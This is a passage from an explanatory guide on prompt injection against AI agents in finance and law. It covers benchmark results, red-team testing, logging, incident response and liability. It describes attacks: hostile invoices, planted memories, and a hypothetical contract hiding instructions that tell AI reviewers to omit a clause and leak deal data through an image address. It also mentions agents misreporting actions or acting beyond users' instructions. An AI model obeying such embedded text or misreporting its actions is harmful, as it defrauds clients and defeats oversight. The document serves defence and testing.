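The measured rate is lower every time, probably because some tasks are easy to attack and others are very hard, as with Opus 5's single weak scenario. After a few attempts, the attacker has usually succeeded on the easy tasks, and further attempts on the hard ones add few successes.

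In the extreme case, an attacker sends the same invoice 500 times and the agent always reacts to it in the same way. The chance of any success then stays at 0.1 percent, but if the invoice works once, it works all 500 times. The average number of successes is 0.5, the same as for 500 independent attempts, so a firm that looks only at the chance of a first success would underestimate the damage from copies.

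However, the risk rises if attackers learn from earlier attempts. A fraudster who sends a false invoice soon knows whether the money has arrived and can change the next one, so later attempts may have a much better chance than 0.1 percent. Anthropic argues that its tests are harder than real attacks because a real attacker seldom knows the target system and risks detection with each attempt. That is reasonable for attacks through a stranger's web page, but less reassuring for attacks by a regular supplier, who has an ordinary reason to send many documents and receives a reply to most of them.

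The 39 percent is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. A success rate that sounds negligible for one document can be unacceptable over a year's worth of documents, so the firm needs to limit the damage a single successful attack can do.

### Tests on financial work

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 31 financial tasks drawn from regulatory cases, such as approving loans and reviewing international transfers. Each agent works with a database that it can change. The test covers 107 weaknesses, such as a way to obtain a fraudulent approval, and attacks each one in eight ways, for a total of 856 attacks. An attack succeeds only if the agent's actions meet conditions set in advance, so a model does not fail just for talking about breaking a rule.

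Across the ten models, success rates ranged from 6.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0 percent for Qwen3-Max. The table gives the rates by type of work, with averages calculated from the published results for each model.

| Type of work | Average of ten models | Qwen3-Max | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 34.0% | 65.2% | 4.5% |
| Risk management | 32.8% | 50.0% | 9.2% |
| Compliance and money laundering | 30.4% | 52.1% | 11.5% |
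| Securities and investment | 25.9% | 53.7% | 2.9% |
| Payments | 24.8% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Credit | 17.4% | 41.3% | 2.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that insurance is vulnerable because claims often involve exceptions and urgency, while credit decisions follow firmer numerical rules. Insurance had the highest rate for only three of the ten models in their results, although they write that it did for most. Compliance was the weakest area for both Claude models. The categories are also unreliable, because the paper's list of scenarios places an automated insurance claim review and an analysis of suspicious transactions under credit. The results therefore don't show that an insurer's agent is in more danger than a lender's.

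FinVault also shows that a model's ranking can depend on whether successes are counted by attack or by weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted slightly more attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but at least one attack succeeded against 26 percent of the weaknesses with Haiku, compared with 21 percent with Sonnet. A bank facing a persistent fraudster should care more about the second measure.

The attacks in FinVault arrive as requests from the agent's user, so the test is closer to a dishonest customer at a bank's help desk than to a hostile sentence in an invoice. The Claude models also tended to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. That caution helps security, but the researchers used their 107 harmless requests to test guards, so the results do not show how much it hindered legitimate work.

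AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL and FIDES, places the hostile text in material the agent reads. In its 16 banking tasks, an agent pays bills, answers questions about spending and changes regular payments, and software then checks the account. Recent models resist most of its standard attacks. GPT-5.5 followed none of the injections in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version, but on the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 20.8 percent of the time. A firm can use AgentDojo as a minimum standard for candidate models. Because each ordinary task has a known correct result, a firm can also use it to measure how many of those tasks an agent fails when a defence is added, as Costa and colleagues did for FIDES.

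FrontierBreach is harder and more recent. PromptArmor took long professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attacker's goals include stealing data, locking files for ransom and changing systems without permission. Attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of cases across the first 21 models tested.

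The ranking near the top is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 7.6 percent (±3.8 points), and Fable 5.2's was 10.0 percent (±4.2 points). All the published rates match whole numbers of successes out of 210, so these two models may differ by only five successes.

PromptArmor sells services for assessing the risks of AI products and promotes FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it will naturally prefer attacks that work. This makes FrontierBreach a demanding test, which suits a buyer comparing models, but its success rates are not estimates of how often ordinary hostile documents succeed.

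Other vendors have built similar tests. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), of StackOne, tested eight models in 215 scenarios involving 24 business services, such as Gmail and Salesforce. The user's request left some doubt about what the agent was allowed to do, as requests at work often do. Without a guard, attacks succeeded 32 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Legal work gets less attention, though the company Alice includes it among the seven types of work in its 147 scenarios.

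### Testing the firm's own agent

The public tests can narrow the choice to two or three models. The firm then has to test each one inside the planned system, with its instructions, tools, document store and safeguards. One example is the accounts-payable agent that receives the stationery supplier's £4,200 invoice.

**The firm should begin by listing the outcomes that must never happen.** For each one, it needs evidence of whether the outcome occurred that does not depend on the agent's own account.

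| Forbidden outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Payment to an account outside the supplier register | The test bank's record of transfers |
| A change to a supplier's bank details | Copies of the register from before and after |
| Confidential data reaching an outsider | A marked dummy record in a test mailbox or server log |
| A summary that omits an important clause | A list of clauses that a lawyer prepared in advance |

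The test should run on a separate copy of the system with dummy records, test accounts and no route to real customers or suppliers. If testers used real records, a successful attack would leak them. The dummy data has to look like the firm's own, including long contracts, poor scans and suppliers with similar names. Each dummy client should have a unique made-up detail, such as a reference number, so that testers can trace any leak to its source.

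Next, testers run hostile and ordinary documents through the system with its safeguards on and off. With three safeguards, five of the eight possible combinations are a good start: all on, all off, and each one off while the other two stay on. The table gives hypothetical results for 200 hostile invoices and 200 ordinary ones.

| Safeguards | Hostile invoices that caused a forbidden payment | Ordinary invoices paid correctly the same day |
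|---|---|---|
| All off | 18 | 196 |
| All on | 0 | 171 |
| Only the guard off | 0 | 185 |
| Only the fixed list of payees off | 5 | 172 |
| Only human approval off | 0 | 179 |

In this example, the list of payees does the most to prevent bad payments and delays almost no invoices. The guard delays the most invoices and stops no payment that the other two safeguards would have missed. The company might let the guard warn an employee instead of holding up the invoice. Before deciding, it should also test the system with two safeguards switched off at once, because several can fail together, as they did in EchoLeak. A passage that looks like ordinary business to one safeguard may also look ordinary to the next, although Anthropic says an attack must defeat both parts of auto mode independently.

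Ordinary invoices are as important to the test as hostile ones, because without them an agent that paid nobody would get a perfect score. Testers should count how many tasks the agent finished correctly, finished incorrectly, refused or passed to an employee, and record how long employees spent on the tasks passed to them.

A model can respond differently to the same document on different days, so testers should run each hostile case several times. They should report the number of attempts per case, the share of attempts that succeeded, and the share of cases with at least one success, because anyone comparing two versions later will need all three.

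### Adaptive testing

Testing the agent on a fixed set of hostile documents shows how it handles known attacks. The firm also needs adaptive testing, in which specialists adjust their attacks based on how the system responds. The specialists should know which safeguards the agent has, since a real attacker may be a former employee or a supplier who has dealt with the agent for years.

These specialists need written authorisation that names the systems, the dates and the actions they may take. The firm should check whether its bank, model vendor and software suppliers must also agree. The contract should limit the time or number of attempts, require the testers to stop if they reach real data, and specify who keeps the documents containing successful attacks. These documents are dangerous, and nobody should store them where the live agent can find them.

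An automated attacker can try far more variations than a person, as GPT-Red showed. But people who know the business may notice weaknesses it misses, such as staff never questioning invoices from one old supplier. A firm has good reason to pay for both kinds of testing if its agent can move large sums.

### Testing again after a change

A passing test result applies only to the system the firm tested. In FrontierBreach, attacks succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 31.4 percent of cases and against the later Kimi K3.1 Pro in 50.0 percent. A firm that upgraded without testing the new model would have wrongly assumed that it was safer.

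Changing even one setting can affect the failure rate. Extended reasoning lowered Opus 4.8's failure rate in coding from 17.44 to 7.03 percent of attempts, but in the browser the rate was 17.8 percent without reasoning and 31.5 percent with it. The firm should therefore repeat the test when it changes the model, its settings, the system prompt, a tool, a guard's threshold or a source of documents. If possible, it should specify the model version in its contract so that the vendor cannot replace the model between tests.

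A full test after every small change would cost too much. The firm can keep a few hundred cases that run automatically after every change, and call in the specialists for larger ones, such as switching to a new model or letting the agent make payments. It should add every attack that has succeeded to the automatic set. The set also needs new cases regularly, or the developers will gradually adjust the agent to pass the old ones.

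### How much a pass proves

If the agent makes no forbidden payment in 200 independent attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 500 hostile invoices would almost certainly include a successful one. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the firm would need about 3,000 independent attacks without a success. Rewording one attack 3,000 times would not be enough, because the results would not be independent.

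Even if 3,000 attacks all failed, the result would apply only to the attacks in the test. An invoice with a false amount and no instruction may still deceive the agent, and a backdoor will stay hidden unless a test document contains its trigger. An attacker who spends a month on the agent may also succeed where specialists failed in a week.

The firm should therefore decide how much freedom to give the agent based on the damage a successful attack could do. If the payment system caps the loss at £500 and the bank can recall the money, passing a few hundred test cases may be enough to start. An agent that can empty the account needs a tighter payment limit, whatever its test results.

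## Detecting an attack, responding and meeting legal duties

An agent that has passed its tests may still follow hostile text. Its operator can find out what happened only if software recorded both what the agent read and what it did. That record also helps a law firm work out which clients to tell, a bank decide whether a reporting deadline has begun, and a customer dispute a payment. US law has not settled who bears the loss when a fraudster tricks a customer's own agent into paying. In October and November 2026, several large US banks changed their terms to put that loss on the customer.

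### What to record

| Entry | What the software saves | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's words, the time, and the client or matter | What the person asked for |
| Documents and passages | The identifier, version and origin of everything placed in the context | Which sessions the hostile text reached |
| Memory | Each note saved or loaded, and its source | Whether the text affected later sessions |
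| Tool calls | The tool, the full details and the result, including blocked calls | What the agent did or tried to do |
| Approvals | Who approved, when, and what their screen showed | Whether the approver could have noticed |
| Output | The answer as displayed, and who received it | Who may have relied on it |
| Configuration | The model version, system prompt, settings and guard scores | Whether the failure can be repeated |

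The surrounding software has to write these entries, because a misled agent may misreport its own actions. In *Prompt injection: Are legal-tech investigations safe during the AI boom?*, Sheehan and Solwa (2026), of the law firm ENS, advise legal teams to keep immutable logs of prompts, tool calls and outputs. They also warn that injected text could make an agent delete audit trails, so the agent should have no access to the log.

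The retrieved passages matter because the model's own citations may omit some of them. A bank would also need the displayed answers to investigate an attack like the Bunq test.

### Keeping secrets out of the log

A complete log would collect every client's prices, account numbers and legal advice in one place, perhaps with weaker protection than the original files. The software can instead save a reference to each document and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so the firm can prove which version the agent read without storing the text in the log. The file stays in the client's folder under its usual restrictions. The firm must then keep every version, or some references will point to files that no longer exist.

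Hashing does not hide short values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, and a computer can hash all of them in seconds to find the match. The software should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key stored elsewhere.

Investigators need the full text of requests, answers and tool calls. The firm can encrypt these log entries with a separate key for each client and give an investigator only the keys for the affected clients. This also eases a conflict between immutable logs and data-protection law in the EU and UK, which forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. When the retention period ends, the firm destroys the key, which leaves the entries in place but unreadable. The firm must suspend this scheduled destruction when an incident or a lawsuit begins.

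Organizations should keep logs for longer than an attack might go unnoticed. If a planted memory changes a payment three months later, logs kept for only 30 days will no longer show where the memory came from. Staff should also be careful about giving logs to an AI agent for analysis, because the logs may contain the attacker's instructions and the agent could follow them.

### Signs of trouble

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
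|---|---|---|
| An action unrelated to the request | The agent opens the supplier register when asked about a lease | The user's request was vague |
| A new destination | A payment, email or web request goes somewhere the firm has never used | A new supplier or client |
| An answer that rests on one unfamiliar document | A recent upload outweighs ten older files | The recent file is the only current one |
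| A new memory after reading outside material | The agent saves a "preference" that the user never expressed | The software summarised badly |
| Repeated blocked calls | The agent tries three ways to reach the same address | A broken tool |

Ordinary software can catch a new destination before the action takes place by checking it against a list of known ones. Unrelated actions are harder to define, but an operator can start by listing the tools each type of request normally needs and flagging the use of any others. To find answers that depend on one document, the software can run the question again without that document and compare the results. This doubles the computation, so it makes sense mainly for answers that will affect a payment or legal advice.

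None of these signs will appear if the agent leaves a paragraph out of a summary. A lawyer who reads the original has the best chance of noticing the omission, and needs to know whom to call.

### The order of response

1. Stop the agent's access.
2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Find every session that read the hostile item or anything derived from it.
4. Remove the item from document stores and memory.
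5. Recheck past outputs.
6. Reverse payments where possible.
7. Notify clients, regulators and others affected.

This order of steps suits one person working alone. If money has left the account, a colleague should call the bank immediately, while the first person revokes the agent's access. The firm may also have to give notice before it finishes investigating, because some deadlines start when it learns of the incident.

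The bank may be able to do little to stop a payment. Under the August 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, a customer can cancel a scheduled transfer before it is processed but cannot stop one already in process. Online wires are final, except that consumers have 30 minutes to cancel an international wire and scheduled wires have a separate cancellation window. The bank may try to cancel a wire on request but accepts no liability if it fails. The response team should search scheduled payments immediately, since those are the easiest to stop.

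Under the same terms, the bank processes a wire by account number even if the number belongs to someone other than the named recipient. A fraudster can therefore succeed by changing only the account number on an invoice. If the customer doesn't report a mistaken or unauthorised wire within 14 days of receiving notice of it, the bank may keep the payment. A company that checks its accounts once a month could miss that deadline. On 24 November, Wells Fargo revised its provisions on verifying and cancelling wires, so customers should check the current wording.

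### One poisoned document in a deal file

Suppose a law firm advises a company that is buying a manufacturer. The seller supplies 2,000 documents, and the firm loads them into its document store on 2 March. One supply contract contains hidden instructions for AI reviewers to omit the clause that lets the manufacturer's largest customer leave after a sale, and to put details of the deal into the web address of an outside image.

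On 15 March the firm starts blocking unknown web addresses. Four days later the software blocks a request the agent made while answering a question about notice periods, and an associate reports it.

The IT staff revoke the agent's credentials for the deal, because the agent might not follow a typed instruction to stop. They also suspend any other agent that can search the same store, and the lawyers continue the review by hand.

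Next, the staff copy the document store, the agent's memory and the logs, and save the contract exactly as it arrived, along with the seller's upload record. They compute hashes of the copies so they can later show that nobody has altered them. They don't delete anything until they have finished these steps.

The firm's staff find in the log that the agent retrieved passages from the contract in 11 sessions but cited it in only 4. In 3 of the 11, the agent saved notes, which it loaded in 5 later sessions where it did not retrieve the contract. The staff therefore have 16 sessions to review, and they would have found only 4 of them by searching the citations. They also look for copies of the contract under other names and for similar hidden text in the seller's other files.

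They quarantine the contract, delete its passages from the search index, and remove the notes and summaries derived from it, using the tracing and rollback methods described earlier. They keep the original in the evidence file.

A lawyer then reads the contract directly and compares it with everything the 16 sessions produced, starting with what the client has already used. The risk report the firm sent on 12 March omits the clause about the largest customer, and the client's board relied on that report when it set its price. Rerunning the agent on the cleaned store could speed up the comparison, but a new answer may differ from the old one by chance, and two identical answers may share a mistake.

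The agent could not make payments, so there are none to reverse. But the log shows two requests to the outside address on 8 and 10 March, before the firm introduced the block. They contained the client's maximum price and part of a memo about the client's tax dispute. The client now has to be told that the firm's advice was wrong and that confidential information has leaked.

### What the law firm owes its client

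State rules of professional conduct bind lawyers in the United States, and most states base theirs on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and Rule 1.6(c) requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make lawyers with managerial authority responsible for supervising other lawyers and outside help, including technology. ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies these rules to generative AI. It requires lawyers to understand a tool's abilities and limits, though not to become experts, and requires firms to set clear policies and train staff. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough.

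The opinion's advice on checking output is weak when documents may be hostile. It allows a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts, and found its summaries accurate, to rely on it for a larger set without reading every document. This works for ordinary errors because a sample can estimate how often they occur. But a seller who hides an instruction in one contract out of 2,000 chooses where the error occurs, and a random sample of 100 would miss that contract 95 percent of the time. Lawyers should therefore combine the sample with screening and read the most important contracts themselves. Two state opinions from February 2025, Texas's Opinion 705 and Oregon's Formal Opinion 2025-205, apply similar duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision.

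Older ABA opinions cover lawyers' duties after a failure. Formal Opinion 483 (2018) requires lawyers to monitor for data breaches, stop them, find out what happened, and tell current clients if material confidential information was probably exposed. The leaked price and memo would count as such information. Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires a lawyer to tell a current client about a material error, meaning one reasonably likely to harm the client or make a reasonable client consider leaving. The missing clause would be a material error even if nothing had leaked.

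Attorney–client privilege lets a client keep confidential legal advice from an opponent or the government. Sheehan and Solwa warn that a poisoned review could miss privileged documents and lead to their disclosure, potentially waiving privilege over entire subjects. The risk is narrower in US federal proceedings. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an inadvertent disclosure does not waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. Rule 502(a) extends a waiver to undisclosed documents on the same subject only if the waiver was intentional. A firm can also ask the court in advance for a Rule 502(d) order, which preserves privilege despite a disclosure in the case.

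The leaked tax memo went to a thief, not an opponent in litigation. US courts often consider similar questions in such cases, including what precautions the client and firm took and how quickly they acted. The firm could use the log to prove both, unless it shows that staff ignored a warning for a week, in which case it could hurt the firm.

A firm that investigates an attack may have to disclose the investigation report. In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill* (2021), a federal court in Washington ordered a law firm to hand over a consultant's report on a cyberattack because the firm would have needed such a report for business reasons anyway. A firm should keep its factual record separate from its lawyers' advice and assume that an opponent may eventually read that record.

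### Reporting deadlines in finance

| Who must report | Rule | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Computer-security incident rule of the federal banking agencies | An incident that has materially disrupted the bank or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines this |
| US brokers and investment advisers | SEC Regulation S-P | Probable access to sensitive customer information, unless harm is unlikely | Tell customers within 30 days |
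| Firms licensed by New York's financial regulator | 23 NYCRR 500.17 | Certain cybersecurity incidents, such as one likely to do material harm to operations | 72 hours |
| EU financial firms | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major incident involving information technology | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness |
| Organisations handling personal data in the EU or UK | Article 33 of the GDPR and UK GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after awareness |

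The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires a second incident report within 72 hours of the first and a final one about a month later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches, so firms should check which version is in force. UK financial firms must promptly tell the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) about anything it would reasonably expect to know.

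These rules predate widespread use of agents, and how they apply to a prompt injection may be unclear. A single payment to a fraudster would seldom disrupt a bank enough to trigger the 36-hour reporting deadline. Under DORA, malicious and unauthorised access to a firm's systems counts towards classifying an incident as major. An attacker who emails an invoice has not logged in to those systems, but the agent that reads it may use its own access on the attacker's behalf. A firm would be prudent to treat this as unauthorised access until a supervisor rules otherwise. DORA requires firms to record all such incidents internally, including minor ones.

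The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes the unlawful alteration of personal data. If an invoice containing injected instructions makes an agent replace a self-employed supplier's bank details, the company may have a data breach to assess even though no data leaked.

Regulators have begun to address AI agents specifically. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, that agents may exceed the authority their users intended and that their decisions can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and decide where a person must be involved. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents. FINRA's suggestions and the Australian Signals Directorate's stricter advice are not binding.

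### Customers who bring their own agents

A bank can log and restrict an agent it runs, but it has much less control over one that a customer has connected to an account.

On 22 September 2026, six banks warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and privacy breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks were NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their report's examples were agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, or that steer buyers to payment methods with weaker protection. The banks also reported that customers were keen to use agents. They proposed that sellers and banks should know when an agent is involved in a transaction, that consumers should be free to choose their AI services, and that different systems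 should work together.

In October, Morgan Stanley began blocking outside AI agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi began restricting them, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Unnamed sources told Mills that agents were operating inside customers' accounts, that some seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted call centres. Morgan Stanley denied having seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. The article does not link the agents' unexpected actions to prompt injection.

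"Unauthorised" in these reports usually means unauthorised by the bank. In *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills told CBS News that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the bank's terms. An agent that logs in this way can do whatever the customer can. Many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed a given action, because they see the action but not the request that led to it.

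Most of the banks in Mills's account have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) likewise reports that outside agents may look at accounts but not move money on their own. This limit prevents a misled agent from paying a fraudster directly, but not from leaking account data.

One argument for customer access is that the money belongs to the customer. An agent could compare accounts and move savings to the one with the best interest rate. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that this would make banks' cheap deposits more expensive. Banks are also building their own assistants while shutting out others. Their commercial motive doesn't remove the security risk, but it is a reason to ask whether a restriction is broader than the risk requires.

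In the US, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act entitles consumers to their account data, and the Act defines "consumer" to include an agent acting for an individual. When Congress passed the Act in 2010, "agent" meant a person or a company. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement the section in 2024 and reopened the rule in 2025.

In the EU and UK, licensed companies can already read account data or start payments with the customer's consent and without the customer's password. The trade body UK Finance has told the FCA that agents using this system could become intermediaries that buy goods and financial products for consumers, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation*. This access is safer than sharing a password because the bank can identify the company, limit what it may do and cut it off, but the agent could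 still follow instructions in a hostile web page.

### Who bears the loss when a misled agent pays

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November 2026. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, the bank's summary, says that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Colliander reports that customers are also responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. They must withdraw its authority in time, keep proof that they did and show it on request, and they remain liable until the bank has been told. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said that customers can grant and revoke an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carries on.

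Other banks have similar terms. Since 27 October, JPMorgan Chase's terms have made customers responsible for all losses from outside AI tools, including losses from unintended actions. Citi's customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the tool or it leaks their login details, though these terms do not cover Citi's own agents. PNC and Citizens made similar announcements in November.

A contract cannot waive the rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers. Regulation E, which implements the Act, limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers. For a lost or stolen card, the limit is generally $50 if the consumer reports the loss within two business days. But a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. Colliander writes that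 neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

If a hostile web page makes a customer's agent send $400 to a fraudster, the bank can argue that the payment was authorised because the customer gave the agent access. The law already treats payments that customers are tricked into sending themselves in much the same way. The customer can answer that software is not a "person" under Regulation E, and that the fraudster, who actually chose the payment, never had permission to use the account. The regulation's official commentary supports part of this answer, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access by fraud. But the fraudster in this example never obtained the login details. The bank's argument seems stronger when the agent was misled, but the customer's seems stronger if the attacker stole the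 credentials from the agent and used them directly.

Evidence may decide individual cases before courts settle the legal principle. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a November conference panel that discussed how a bank might see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A log of the customer's request and the page the agent read could supply the missing information, but the company that provides the agent usually holds that log and has its own reason to be careful about what it releases. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers see the conditions for litigation.

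Banks may also try to recover losses from the agent's provider, though a small provider might be unable to pay. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use*, anyone who accesses account data through the bank's systems agrees to cover the bank's losses, including those from a data breach at another company they shared the data with.

Businesses have less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted as law, governs most business wires. If the bank and customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by an order even if nobody authorised it. When an accounts-payable agent uses the company's valid credentials to pay a fraudster, the payment passes that procedure, so the company will usually bear the loss unless it can recover the money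 from the fraudster, its insurer or the agent's supplier.

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities that a fraudster tricked into paying. They were not written for cases where the fraudster tricked only the software. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability as unresolved and looks to the FCA's review of AI to address the main barrier. In its survey of 100 finance and risk managers at online retailers, most of the retailers were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

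Until the law is clearer, a customer who wants an agent to pay for things can give it a separate account with a small balance and no overdraft. They should save the instructions they gave it, and tell the bank in writing on the day they withdraw the agent's access.
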